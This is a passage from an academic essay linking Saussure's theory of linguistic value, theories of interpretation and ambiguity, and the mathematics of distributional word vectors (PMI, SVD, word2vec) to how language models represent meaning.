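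The choice between the strong and weak readings affects what a language model would need in order to have signifieds. On the strong reading, a model that captured all the relevant relations among words would have captured the signifieds. On the weak reading, it would also need something to exchange the words for. Saussure calls this an idea, so the weak reading doesn't by itself require contact with referents.

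Much in the *Course* supports the strong reading. Saussure says that the most precise characteristic of concepts is "being what the others are not". He adds that the concept "to judge", which French speakers link to *juger*, is initially nothing, only a value that comes from its relations with similar values. On 4 July he told his students that the signified alone "is nothing", and that the diagram joining it to a signifier shows only "a secondary product of value". In manuscripts from 1891 that Joseph quotes, Saussure treated "value", "meaning" and "signification" as synonyms. Joseph describes signifiers and signifieds as values that consist only of differences, and Gasparov says that the entities of a language have no positive identity of their own.

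Other passages support the weak reading. Saussure calls value "one element in signification" and says that a value needs both exchange and comparison, a point he also made on 30 June about a 20-franc coin. If signification and value were the same, it would make little sense for him to say that *mouton* and "sheep" can share a signification but differ in value, or that a change in a neighbouring word can alter a word's value without affecting its meaning. A defender of the strong reading could answer that by "signification" and "meaning" in these passages he means only what speakers use a word for on a particular occasion, which would belong to parole.

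Saussure seems to have changed his mind more than once. Sofia's *Sur le concept de « valeur pure »* traces his views through his last lectures. On 12 May 1911 he told his students to distinguish carefully between the relation inside a sign and the relations among signs, and said that the first could exist without the others. By the end of June he said that the relation inside a sign wasn't enough, and on 4 July he called it secondary. But in his own notes for the last lecture, he wrote that value involves both kinds of relation at once, and that trying to see whether they differ can drive the mind to despair.

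Sofia found that the editors first copied out a statement that the two relations are very difficult to distinguish, then crossed it out and wrote that the reader must distinguish them carefully. Roy Harris, the English translator of the student's notes, did the opposite in a nearby sentence, writing that the two relations "merge". The French verb, *se confondent*, can mean either that they merge or that people confuse them.

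The texts therefore don't settle which reading is right, though Saussure's notes for the last lecture favour the weak one. *The Issue of Value in Saussure and Vološinov* follows the linguist Simon Bouquet in finding three kinds of value in Saussure, one from within the sign, one from the system and one from discourse. This also counts against reducing his account of value to a single formula. Even so, Sofia observes that scholars have most often repeated the strong version.

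### Where content comes from

One objection to the strong reading is that it is circular. If "dread" means whatever "fear" and "be afraid" do not, and each of these means whatever the others do not, we never learn what any of them means.

Sofia illustrates the structure of the problem with a system of four terms, A, B, C and D. If the only fact about each term is that it coexists with the other three, then A is the term related to B, C and D, B is the term related to A, C and D, and so on. Each letter abbreviates relations to the other letters, which are abbreviations too. The same is true if we define A as the term that differs from B, C and D. Swapping the labels A and B throughout would leave the system unchanged.

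Sofia then gives each term a partner to stand for the other side of the sign. The eight elements form 28 pairs, and he shows that each pair can have its own numerical code. But if all the relations are of one kind, nothing distinguishes the four pairs that are supposed to be signs from the other pairs, or the signifiers from the signifieds. He concludes that a language with signs can't consist only of relations among coexisting terms.

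This rules out the claim that a language contains only differences. It leaves open a more careful strong reading, in which signifieds consist only of their differences from one another and a separate relation pairs them with signifiers. Saussure allows for such a relation when he calls the combination of signifier and signified a positive fact. Anyone who holds this reading still has to explain how differences could give a signified any content.

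A structuralist can begin with Saussure's advice to start from the whole. Definitions that depend on one another can still have content, just as two equations can together determine numbers that neither determines alone. For example, "x plus y equals 5" and "x minus y equals 1" together make x equal to 3 and y equal to 2. This works because the equations specify particular relations between x and y. If the only condition were that x and y are different numbers, there would be infinitely many solutions.

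The structuralist needs relations more specific than bare difference, and Saussure provides them. He distinguishes syntagmatic relations, between units that occur together in one stretch of speech, from associative relations, between units that speakers connect in memory. In his lectures he compares a word to a column in a building. A Doric column's relation to the frieze it supports is like a syntagmatic relation, and its relation to the Ionic and Corinthian columns it brings to mind is like an associative one.

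Even one such relation can break the symmetry in Sofia's example. Suppose that C can follow A or B, that D can follow only B, and that no other sequences are possible. Then B is the only term that two others can follow, and A is the only term that exactly one other can follow. C is the only term that can follow two others, and D is the only term that can follow exactly one. These descriptions identify every term without naming any. If the words of a language are related as unevenly as this, defining them through one another needn't be viciously circular.

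But a unique place in a pattern may not amount to a meaning. The same four-term pattern could hold among words for food or steps in a dance. A whole language has a far richer pattern, which would be much harder to match by accident, but that doesn't settle whether the pattern alone makes one word mean "sheep" and another mean "fear". Whether it could also fix what the words refer to is a further question. The structuralist can reply that a signified has no content besides its place, just as a knight in chess is nothing more than its role in the game. But chess players don't need to know what a knight is about, whereas people who use the word "sheep" usually mean something by it that isn't another word.

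Saussure's picture of thought and sound suggests another answer, that content comes from the mass of thought that the language divides. If that mass is completely shapeless, it can't explain why one portion concerns sheep and another fear. If it has some shape, a signified gets its content partly from the mass and partly from where the language draws boundaries. French speakers use one verb for renting from someone and renting to someone, yet they still tell the two apart. This is better evidence for the second possibility, and so for the weak reading.

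## How one word comes to mean different things

The French verb *louer* can mean either "to rent out" or "to rent from someone", and a landlord and tenant can both use it without confusion. English speakers likewise distinguish the different meanings of "bank", "run" and most other common words. They can also use a word in a new sense and expect to be understood. This capacity is called interpretive flexibility, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that every signifier has a single signified.

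### The main kinds of variation

"Bank" can mean the side of a river or a financial institution. Linguists call this homonymy because English speakers see no connection between the two meanings, and Saussure could describe it as two signs whose signifiers happen to coincide. In polysemy, one word has several related senses. *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982) points out that the financial "bank" can also mean the building, or the reserve of chips in a betting game. The line between homonymy and polysemy isn't sharp, because it depends on whether speakers sense a link. French speakers, for example, came to connect *décrépit* and *décrépi*, although the two words have different origins.

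In metonymy, a speaker refers to something by naming something connected with it. A waiter who says "table five wants the bill" means the people sitting there. Metaphor works through likeness, so "my lawyer is a shark" means the lawyer is ruthless. Either can turn into polysemy if enough people repeat it. The "mouth" of a river was presumably once a fresh comparison, and dictionaries now list it as a sense of the word.

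Context also changes a word's meaning in smaller ways, so often that people rarely notice. Someone who says "the fridge is empty" before lunch means that there is nothing in it to eat, and half a jar of mustard doesn't make the remark false. But if two people are about to carry the fridge downstairs, the same jar does make it false.

A person who ironically says "lovely weather" in a downpour still uses "lovely" in its ordinary sense, and the joke depends on that. The speaker's attitude to the sentence changes instead. Clark and Richard Gerrig proposed in 1984 that ironic speakers pretend to be someone foolish enough to mean it.

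### From what the words mean to what the speaker means

The British philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how hearers get from what a speaker says to what the speaker means, in lectures in 1967. He argued that hearers assume speakers are cooperating. Cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs, say what they believe, keep to the point and try to be clear.

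Grice's example is a teacher who writes a reference for a student applying for a job in philosophy. He says only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader notices that this is too little information. The teacher must know more, and must know that the reader wants it. If the teacher is still cooperating, he probably wants to convey something he would rather not write down, which is that the student is no good at philosophy. Grice called such a message an implicature. The teacher could cancel it by adding that the student is also the best philosopher he has taught. The reader has to know the conventional meaning of "attendance" to work out the message, although that meaning doesn't contain it.

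On this account, understanding someone means recognising what they intend to convey. Bender and Koller (2020) also rely heavily on intention when they argue, in *Climbing towards NLU*, that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who set out relevance theory in a 1986 book, thought that Grice had brought in this kind of reasoning too late. Before a hearer can ask why someone said that the fridge is empty, the hearer has to decide how empty the speaker means, and they argued that this takes inference too. A hearer considers interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that yields enough useful conclusions to justify the effort. For a guest who has just asked about lunch, "there is nothing to eat" comes to mind easily and answers the question, so the guest looks no further. Sperber and Wilson explain metaphor in the same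 way, as a loosening of the concept that "shark" normally conveys.

Relevance theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any interpretation after the fact, because nobody has a good independent measure of the effort or of the useful conclusions. Hearers may also need less inference than either theory suggests. "Can you pass the salt?" is such a standard request that English speakers may simply have learned it as one. Linguists still disagree about how much of interpretation convention explains, but it can't explain all of it, because people understand words that have no conventional meaning yet.

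### Coinage on the spot

If someone asks whether your newspaper was properly porched this morning, you have no stored sense of the verb to look up, because English has a noun "porch" but no established verb. Clark and Murphy's other examples include a sister who "managed to Houdini her way into her office" and a police car that "sirened up to the accident".

Clark and Murphy argue that nobody could list the possible senses of such words in advance. In the right circumstances, "to porch" could mean to turn something into a porch, to add a porch to it, or even to disarm someone with a drawing of one. A hearer finds the intended sense by assuming that the speaker designed the expression for this audience. The speaker must have had good reason to think that the hearer could work out a single interpretation from their common ground, the knowledge and beliefs they take each other to share. This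 common ground may come from belonging to the same community, from seeing something together, or from what one of them has already said.

Clark tested this by asking people to interpret "The photographer asked the man to do a Napoleon for the camera". Most took it to mean tucking a hand inside the coat. He also gave them "I have always wanted to do a Nancy King to the salad". Nancy King is an invented name, so nobody could interpret the sentence without further information. People who read a story about her that pointed to one suitable act accepted the sentence and interpreted it as Clark had predicted. Those who read a story that ruled out any such interpretation rejected it.

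People can use the same reasoning to work out what an ordinary phrase refers to. In another experiment, a researcher showed Stanford students a photograph of President Ronald Reagan standing beside his much less well-known budget director, David Stockman. When he asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", the students assumed that he meant Reagan. When he asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", only two of 20 assumed this. "This man" had the same conventional meaning both times, but the students inferred which man he meant from how confident he seemed that they would know.

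Understanding a new word needn't take much extra time. Gerrig and Clark compared "She had a special way of spicing omelettes" with the same sentence using "herbing", which is not an established verb. A preceding sentence about seasoning helped readers more with "herbing" than with "spicing", as we would expect if readers were working out the sense of "herbing" but retrieving the sense of "spicing" from memory.

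The two processes may not be entirely separate. *Eponymous verb phrases and ambiguity resolution* describes experiments with phrases such as "do a John Travolta", for which readers have to create a sense from what they remember about the actor. The researchers first identified the most common interpretation of each phrase, then wrote stories that favoured either that interpretation or a rarer one. The common interpretations had an advantage, as the common senses of ordinary ambiguous words do. In *Making sense of nonce sense*, Clark (1983) concluded that the main theory of how people understand sentences should cover coinages and explain how hearers infer what a speaker intends by each word.

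Compounds are a less obvious case. "Two China trips" would usually mean two journeys to China, but a travelling lecturer could use it for two tours of Europe to give talks about China. In "axe murderer" the first noun names the weapon, but in "child murderer" it usually names the victim. *Context and compound nominals* (2020) argues that such phrases contain a hidden element that gets its value from the context, somewhat as "here" gets its value from where the speaker is. If so, the rules of English contribute more to the meaning than Clark's examples suggest, because they specify what kind of information the hearer has to supply from context.

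### Why the sign is both fixed and changeable

All this seems to conflict with Saussure's claim that individuals have no power over signs. In principle any signifier could go with any signified, but a community inherits its signs and its members have to accept them as they are. Saussure compares this to a stacked deck, where a player is invited to choose a card but can only choose one particular card.

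One of his reasons is that signs are arbitrary, so people have no grounds for debating them. They can give reasons for preferring monogamy to polygamy, or the reverse, but not for preferring *soeur* to "sister". A language also has far too many signs to replace at once, whereas an alphabet has only a few dozen letters. His most important reason is that everybody takes part in the language all the time, and a whole society is slow to change its habits.

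Yet signs do change. Latin *necare* meant "kill", and its French descendant *noyer* means "drown". Both the sound and the concept changed, but Saussure sees no use in separating the two changes. He says the bond between sound and concept loosened and shifted. The bond can also shift when the signifier stays much the same. In the popular Latin of the fourth or fifth century, *necare* already meant "drown".

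Arbitrariness helps to explain this too. If nothing about killing or drowning requires a particular sound, only continued use ties the sound to the meaning, and use drifts. Saussure thinks that drift needs both time and a community. He guesses that the language of a person who lived alone for several centuries would not change. He also predicts that the inventor of an artificial language such as Esperanto would lose control of it once people began to use it, and he compares the inventor to a hen that has hatched a duck's egg.

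Saussure would treat one person's use of "do a Napoleon" as an act of parole, which does not change English. The phrase would enter langue only if the community took it up, as happened with "boycott". In 1880, tenants and their neighbours in the west of Ireland refused to deal with a land agent called Charles Boycott, and within months newspapers were using his name as a verb.

A theory of langue can therefore describe the conventions that speakers adapt and some of the senses that result. It can include both signs that sound like "bank", the established senses of each, and the pattern "do a" followed by a name. It can't include every sense that a speaker might give to "porch", if Clark and Murphy are right that nobody could list them. A defender of Saussure could reply that langue need only contain the gap that *Context and compound nominals* describes, and that filling it belongs to parole.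 That division is reasonable, but it leaves the hearer's interpretation to the linguistics of parole, which Saussure never taught.

It also raises a problem for one of his definitions. Saussure defines langue as speech minus speaking, and describes it as the linguistic habits that allow someone "to understand and to be understood". These habits aren't enough to understand "do a Napoleon", because a hearer also has to know about Napoleon and know that the speaker expects this.

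### Theories in which meaning never settles

Several later writers made flexibility central to the theory of signs. The French critic Roland Barthes did so with connotation, an idea he developed from Hjelmslev. In *Mythologies* (1957), he describes a magazine cover of a young Black soldier in French uniform saluting. The picture and what it depicts make up one sign. That sign is then the signifier of a second sign, whose signified is that France is a great empire that all its subjects serve faithfully. Barthes thought people take messages at this second level for plain facts because the first level looks so innocent.

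Connotation explains how a sign can mean more than it shows, but a reader needs the right background to recognize the second meaning, and may recognize it and still reject it. Connotation also seems to require that the sign already has a first, literal meaning. Barthes came to doubt this, and in *S/Z* (1970) he argued that the supposedly literal meaning is only the last of the connotations, the one that seems to settle how the text should be read.

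Peirce's account of the sign leads to a similar difficulty. The interpretant, the meaning a sign has for someone, is itself a sign, so it can have its own interpretant. Anyone who looks up "sheep" in a dictionary finds "ruminant", then looks that up, and so on. The semiotician Umberto Eco called this unlimited semiosis. But Peirce thought a chain of interpretation could end in a habit. A person who has understood that diamonds are hard will expect one to scratch glass, without having to translate "hard" into more words. Eco later objected to critics who took unlimited semiosis to mean that a text can have any meaning. He thought readers can show that some readings of a text are bad, even if nobody can prove which is best.

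In 1957 the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan inverted Saussure's diagram, putting the signifier on top, and treated the line between the two parts as a barrier. He drew two identical doors, one marked "Ladies" and the other "Gentlemen", to show that a difference between signifiers can create a distinction that isn't visible in the doors themselves. He thought that the signified keeps sliding beneath the chain of signifiers, and that a sentence gets its meaning only in retrospect, once it ends. This is plausible for some sentences, such as "she dropped the bat when it bit her", where a listener may have to reinterpret "bat" at the end. Yet Lacan also said that meaning is pinned down at certain points, as buttons pin the stuffing of a mattress, and that a person needs some of these points to be sane. His evidence came mostly from psychoanalysis, so it is of little use for judging how far the meanings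 of ordinary words slide.

Jacques Derrida drew the most radical conclusion from Saussure's theory. In *Of Grammatology* (1967) he argued that if a signified is only its differences from other signifieds, grasping it always leads on to the others, and no last signified means something by itself. He coined the word *différance* to combine differing with deferring. His argument relies on the strong reading of Saussure's theory of value. On the weak reading, a sign can also be exchanged for something other than signs, so the movement from one signified to the next may end there. Even on the strong reading, two people can agree to meet at a bank without any final guarantee of what "bank" means. Derrida accepted that contexts can be fairly stable, though he denied that any context is ever completely closed.

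These theories concern what could happen to meaning, and give no idea of how much people's understanding of a word varies in practice.

### How far people share their concepts

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to count the different concepts that people attach to the same word. They gave each of 1,799 people in the United States one target, such as "finch" or Abraham Lincoln, from a set of ten animals or ten politicians. The other nine members of the set form 36 pairs, and for each pair people chose the member that was more like the target. For example, people given "finch" chose whether it was more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers asked every question twice, and also asked people to guess how many others out of 100 would agree with them.

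People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing. The researchers then sorted people into clusters with similar answers. Their statistical model adds a cluster only if doing so improves its predictions of the answers enough, given how often individuals contradict themselves. In samples of up to 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 clusters for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians.

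To estimate how many clusters the sample had missed, they borrowed a method ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. If many species were seen only once, others were probably missed. In its simplest form, the method squares the number of clusters with one member, divides by twice the number with two members, and adds the result to the number of clusters found, with a small correction for sample size. If a sample of 100 people had ten clusters, four with one member and two with two, the estimate would be about 14. The researchers used a refined version, which gave estimates of up to about 50 concepts for a single word.

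The large number of clusters matters because no single cluster held nearly everyone. The chance that two randomly chosen people shared a cluster was between about 14% and 70% for the animals, depending on the word, and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

People were largely unaware of this. They expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%. Their guesses rose only for answers almost everyone gave.

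In a second experiment, a thousand people judged whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two animals or two politicians. The number of clusters was similar, from 6 to 11 for animals and from 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of this disagreement may be about the word "graceful" and not about seals.

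People in different clusters may not have different signifieds. Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* notes that the team avoided the dispute about what concepts are. Two people may disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still call exactly the same birds finches. Saussure thought that langue is not complete in any single speaker, so he could say that the study measured only each speaker's part of it. That would protect the idea of a shared signified, but it would also mean that speakers share less than they suppose.

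### Why languages keep ambiguous words

If ambiguity caused constant trouble, it would probably disappear from languages. The American linguist Noam Chomsky has cited its survival as a sign that language is not well designed for communication. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue the opposite in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*.

They measure a hearer's uncertainty in bits. If the two main meanings of "bank" are equally likely, a hearer needs one bit to choose between them. If half of conversations are about money and half about rivers, and the topic makes one meaning 99% likely, the remaining uncertainty is only about 0.08 bits. A language with a separate word for each meaning would supply a whole bit where the hearer needed less than a tenth of one. Whenever context is informative about meaning, it lowers the average uncertainty. An efficient language leaves out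 what context already supplies, so its words look ambiguous out of context.

They also argue that reusing words saves effort. Short and familiar words are easier to use, but there are only so many of them. Two meanings can share one of these words with little confusion if they rarely occur in the same context. Pilots accept extra effort when they say "Bravo" for the letter B, because the longer word is easier to understand over a noisy radio.

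If this second argument is right, easier words should have more meanings. The researchers tested this with a database of about 65,000 English, 311,000 German and 278,000 Dutch word forms. In all three languages, shorter and more frequent forms had more homophones. Forms with more typical sequences of sounds also had more in German and Dutch, but not in English. In a separate test on more than 25,000 English nouns, verbs and adjectives, polysemy was greater for words that were shorter, more frequent or more typical in sound. The effect of frequency is the hardest to interpret, because a word with more meanings has more occasions for use. The effect of length is more convincing, because it remained after the researchers controlled for frequency. Still, English, German and Dutch are closely related, and the pattern might be weaker in other languages.

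Svenonius, in *Language is only used for communication*, replies that the argument misses Chomsky's point, because Chomsky is interested in language as a biological capacity for building structured expressions. A vocabulary could become efficient through centuries of use even if that capacity had evolved for something else. This seems right about the origin of language, but it doesn't affect the explanation of why so many words are ambiguous.

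A more relevant difficulty is that Piantadosi and colleagues assume that speakers and hearers have very similar expectations about language and the world. The study of finches and politicians, which Piantadosi co-wrote, suggests that people overestimate this similarity. The assumption and the finding are compatible if most conversations don't depend on the differences. When someone asks a friend to look at the finch, the friend needs to find the right bird, and it doesn't matter how similar either of them thinks finches are to whales. People arguing about whether a politician is "honest" are more likely to misunderstand each other, and they may not realise that they are using the word differently.

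### What a link between signifiers and signifieds has to allow

Any system that matches signifiers to signifieds as speakers do must allow many-to-many matches. "Bank" has several signifieds, while "sofa" and "couch" have nearly the same one. Listing several senses for each word would cover the established cases, but the system would still need the surrounding words or the situation to select the right sense. Many language models compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, which at least makes this selection possible.

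Coinages require more of the hearer, because the right sense isn't on any list. To interpret "do a Napoleon", a hearer has to combine a known pattern with a fact about Napoleon and an estimate of what the speaker expects others to know. "Do a Nancy King" tests the same ability with a name the hearer may not know. A hearer who has heard the relevant story should be able to say what the phrase means, and otherwise should ask who Nancy King is.

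## How distributional models turn patterns of use into vectors

Saussure described a language as a system of signs that limit one another, but he gave no way to measure those limits. Distributional models provide one. A program counts which words occur in which contexts in a large collection of text, called a corpus, and turns the counts into vectors that can be compared by arithmetic. Zellig Harris, one of the two linguists usually credited with the idea, designed his method to work without appealing to meaning.

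### Harris and Firth

Harris took his structuralism mainly from the American linguist Leonard Bloomfield. But he also assumed that the linguistic side of meaning consists of differences between the elements of a language, not of links to things outside it. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, traces this basic assumption back to the *Course*.

He wanted to describe a language completely from the way its elements occur together. *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis* (Mickus, 2024) illustrates the method with a sentence that says an office is open from nine to five on a certain day. In a large corpus, only the names of days are likely to fill that place. If they can replace one another in other sentences too, a linguist can put them in one class. Because the days belong to one class, "The university is closed this Wednesday" and "The library is closed this Sunday" offer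 the same context for "university" and "library". The linguist can then put those two words in another class without knowing what a library is.

Harris applied the method mostly to sounds and parts of words. *Why Can Computers Understand Natural Language?* (Gastaldi, 2021) describes a table in which Harris listed sounds in the rows and their surroundings in the columns. The *k* sounds in "car", "doctor" and "key" differ slightly, but no two of them occur in the same surroundings, so Harris could treat them as variants of one unit. Later models use the same kind of table for words.

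Harris thought that a distributional description of language would be complete "without intrusion of other features such as history or meaning". He also wrote that if words A and B differ more in meaning than A and C do, their distributions will often differ more too. But he didn't equate distribution with meaning, and Gastaldi points out that hardly anyone who cites Harris's 1954 article mentions how firmly he separated them.

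Firth, who supplied the field's slogan about the company a word keeps, had a broader idea of context. He held that part of the meaning of "ass" in "an egregious ass" is that it occurs with "egregious", which he called collocation. But he also wrote of a "context of situation", and Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep?* (2022), conclude that he and Harris had quite different theories. Harris's is confined to relations among linguistic forms, while Firth's also includes the wider context.

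Language Log's *Back to Bacon* notes that Firth's famous paragraph has a footnote to Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher associated with the idea that a word's meaning is its use. A corpus preserves only part of that use. It contains the words around "egregious" but not the setting, the quarrel or the person it described, so distributional models follow Harris more closely than Firth.

### Weak and strong versions of the hypothesis

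The weak version of the distributional hypothesis is that words with similar distributions tend to have similar meanings, whatever meanings are. The strong version is that a word's distribution is its meaning.

The weak version is compatible with almost any theory of meaning. If "sheep" means a certain animal, and that animal lives in fields, people will often write "sheep" near "field". The meaning then explains the distribution. Good evidence supports this version. Herbert Rubenstein and John Goodenough reported in 1965 that people tend to judge words as more similar when their distributions are more similar, and Arseniev-Koehler (2021), in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, notes that the same holds for modern word vectors. Both versions predict these results, so the results don't support the strong version over the weak one.

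According to Gastaldi, Lenci (2008) distinguished the two versions and treated the strong one as a claim about causes. In Lenci's account, a person who repeatedly meets a word in different contexts forms a mental representation of its typical contexts, and this shapes what the word means to that person. Someone could accept this without believing that meaning is only distribution. Arseniev-Koehler suggests a similar compromise, in which people learn part of meaning from distributions. This fits words such as "epistemic", which nobody could learn by looking at or touching something.

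Sahlgren defends the strong version. He writes that distributional models capture the meanings "that are in the text", not those in people's heads or in the world. He thinks critics who complain that the models lack concepts and referents are missing the point, because a structuralist recognises no meanings except relations among words. This answer will satisfy only people who already accept the strong reading of Saussure's theory of value, because it gives no one else a reason to think that relations among words are enough.

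### Counting contexts

The simplest distributional model is a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, which may be a neighbouring word or a whole document. The invented counts below are for two groups of contexts, field and plate. A word occurs in a field context when words such as "graze" or "shepherd" are nearby, and in a plate context when words such as "roast" or "gravy" are.

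| Word | Field contexts | Plate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| sheep | 40 | 2 |
| mutton | 2 | 20 |
| *mouton* | 40 | 20 |

Each row is a vector. The usual way to compare two vectors is by the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The dot product, a · b, is the sum of the products of matching entries. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For *mouton* and "sheep", the dot product is 40 × 40 + 20 × 2, or 1,640. The lengths are about 44.72 and 40.05, and their product is about 1,791. Dividing 1,640 by 1,791 gives a cosine of about 0.92. The cosine is about 0.53 for *mouton* and "mutton", and 0.15 for "sheep" and "mutton". A cosine of 1 means that two words are spread across the contexts in the same proportions and, because counts are never negative, a cosine of 0 means that they share no contexts.

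This captures something of what Saussure meant when he said that *mouton* and "sheep" differ in value. "Sheep" rarely occurs in plate contexts because English speakers have "mutton" for the meat. If they gave up "mutton" and said "sheep" instead, the row for "sheep" would become (42, 22), and its cosine with *mouton* would rise to almost exactly 1. Saussure likewise said that if one of the French verbs for fear were lost, its content would go to its competitors. But calculating the cosine of "sheep" and *mouton* doesn't require the row for "mutton", so the competition between the English words affects the result only through the occurrences that "sheep" has lost.

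The comparison between French and English also requires knowing a good deal about how the two languages correspond. A French corpus contains *paître* and *rôti*, not "graze" and "roast", so someone has to decide that the French words belong in the same columns as the English ones. Haspelmath's table of words for trees and forests had the same weakness. The cosine of "sheep" and "mutton" doesn't have this problem, because both words are English.

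Raw counts have another drawback, which is that common words such as "the" occur near almost everything. Researchers therefore often replace each count with the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the word and the context:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ]

Here p(w, c) is the share of all occurrences in the table that involve both the word and the context, p(w) is the share that involve the word, and p(c) is the share that involve the context. If the word and the context were unrelated, p(w, c) would equal p(w) × p(c), and the PMI would be zero.

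The two English rows contain 64 occurrences. Using base-2 logarithms, the PMI of "sheep" and field contexts is about 0.54, while that of "mutton" and plate contexts is about 1.40. The second association is stronger, although its count is half as large, because both "mutton" and plate contexts are rarer. The other two combinations each have a PMI of about −2.85. Many researchers set negative values to zero, which would reduce the cosine of "sheep" and "mutton" from 0.15 to 0. The measured similarity between two words therefore depends partly on how the researcher weights the table.

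### Words that share no context

A real table has many thousands of columns and is mostly zeros. Researchers often compress it, which can reveal similarities that the original counts don't show.

Suppose "she" occurs ten times before "says" and never before "say", "we" occurs ten times before "say" and never before "says", and "who" occurs ten times before each. With "says" and "say" as the columns, the rows for "she", "we" and "who" are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10). The cosine of "she" and "we" is 0, because they have no context in common. Singular value decomposition, a standard method of compression, finds the single dimension that preserves as much of the table as possible. Here that dimension gives "says" and "say" equal weight. Both "she" and "we" become (5, 5), and their cosine rises to 1 because "who" occurs before both verbs.

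The example is unrealistically small, since one dimension can't distinguish any of these words by their direction. Working models keep a few hundred dimensions. But the same thing happens on a large scale in latent semantic analysis, a model that the psychologist Thomas Landauer and his colleagues developed in the 1990s from tables of words and documents. Gastaldi reports that over 99% of the word pairs the model treats as highly similar never occur in the same document or passage. The model gives "a circle's diameter" a cosine of 0.55 with "radius of the sphere", but "music of the spheres" scores only 0.03.

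Compressing the table follows Saussure's advice to start from the whole language more closely than simple counting does, because the similarity of "she" and "we" in a compressed table depends on how other words are distributed.

### Learning vectors by prediction

In 2013, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program that learns vectors without first building a table. One version, skip-gram, uses each word in a corpus to predict the words around it. Another averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle.

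Google released vectors for a vocabulary of three million words and phrases. The program that produced them takes in "house" as a list of three million numbers, all zero except for a 1 in the position assigned to that word. It turns this list into a vector of 300 numbers, which it adjusts during training much as a language model does. After training, researchers discard the predictions and keep the vectors.

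Predicting one word out of three million is slow, so skip-gram usually learns an easier task. The program takes a real pair of a word and a neighbour from the corpus, along with one or more random pairs, and learns to tell the real pair from the others. Every word has one vector for when it is the target and another for when it is a neighbour. The program calculates the probability that a pair is real as 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x is the dot product of the pair's two vectors.

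In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out what this training aims at, and the counts for "sheep" can illustrate their result. "Sheep" occurs in field contexts 40 times. If the program makes one random pair for every real one, it will combine "sheep" with a field context by chance about 42 × 42 / 64 times, or 27.6. The best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is therefore 40 / (40 + 27.6), or about 0.59. To produce that probability, the dot product has to be the natural logarithm of 40 / 27.6, which is about 0.37. This is exactly the PMI of "sheep" and field contexts, now with natural logarithms. If the program makes k random pairs for each real one, the target becomes:

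x = PMI(w, c) − log k

Skip-gram implicitly compresses a table of mutual information between words and contexts. With only 300 numbers per word, it can't match every cell, and training penalizes errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones. Levy and Goldberg also found that older count-based models did about as well when given some of word2vec's settings. Gastaldi concludes that the neural network is only an efficient way of encoding information already contained in the pattern of words and contexts. That seems right for word2vec, but larger language models compute far more complicated functions of their contexts. Gastaldi and Pellissier (2021) accept in *The calculus of language* that researchers would have to establish the link to simpler models again for these larger ones.

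### Neighbours and substitutes

Saussure's associative relations were very loose. "Teaching" might bring to mind "teacher" because they share a stem, "education" because their meanings are related, or an unrelated word that happens to sound similar. Hjelmslev narrowed this to paradigmatic relations, which hold between units that could fill the same place. In "the wolf is hungry", "hungry" has a syntagmatic relation to "wolf", which appears with it, and a paradigmatic relation to "thirsty", which a speaker could have chosen instead.

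Sahlgren argues that the type of table determines which relation a model captures. A table of words by documents gives similar vectors to words that occur together, so it captures syntagmatic relations. A table of words by neighbouring words gives similar vectors to words that have the same neighbours, even if they never occur together, so it captures paradigmatic relations. In the sentence "whereof one cannot speak thereof one must be silent", "whereof" and "thereof" are both followed by "one", so a table that counts only the next word gives them identical vectors.

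He compared the two approaches on ten million words of English school texts. When he counted occurrences in passages of about 150 words, the words closest to "knife" included "cut", "blade" and "spoon", as well as Noni and Nimuk, a boy and his dog in a story where a knife plays a key part. When he counted only two words on either side, "knife" was close to "spoon", "hammer", "shovel" and "pencil".

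Gastaldi thinks Sahlgren's distinction is too sharp. Latent semantic analysis uses documents but still finds similarities between words that never occur together. Conversely, tables of neighbouring words capture some syntagmatic relations. If a program counts five words on either side, "San" and "Francisco" share eight of their ten neighbours each time they occur together, so their vectors become similar even though neither word can replace the other. Gastaldi is right that the difference is one of degree, but Sahlgren's experiment shows that it can still be large.

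### Language models as models of the paradigmatic axis

A language model predicts p(t | c), the probability of a term t in a context c. After "she poured the tea into the", it should give some probability to "mug" and "pot" as well as "cup", because a writer could have chosen any of them. Mickus argues that these probabilities describe a paradigm. It doesn't matter much which word the writer used. The context contributes the syntagmatic relations, which limit the words that can fill the place.

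To test this, Mickus trained small models on 20 million sentences, half from books and half from Wikipedia. The models filled in a missing word from the rest of the sentence. One model received word order and another did not. Mickus also trained the version of word2vec that predicts a word from the words around it.

For each gap, Mickus drew up a set of likely candidates, using a probability cut-off chosen on separate sentences so that the set would include the original word about 80% of the time. If these sets are paradigms, their members should at least fit the grammar of the sentence, so Mickus checked in Wiktionary whether each candidate could be the same part of speech as the original word. In each cell below, the first percentage is for books and the second is for Wikipedia.

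| Model | Ranked the original word first | Candidates with a matching part of speech | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With word order | 45%, 40% | 87%, 84% | 42 |
| Without word order | 29%, 19% | 77%, 72% | 285 |
| word2vec | 3%, 3% | 60%, 61% | 26,441 |

Word order clearly helped. The model that received it also produced larger candidate sets for nouns (47 on average) and verbs (51) than for articles (21), which makes sense because English has many nouns and few articles.

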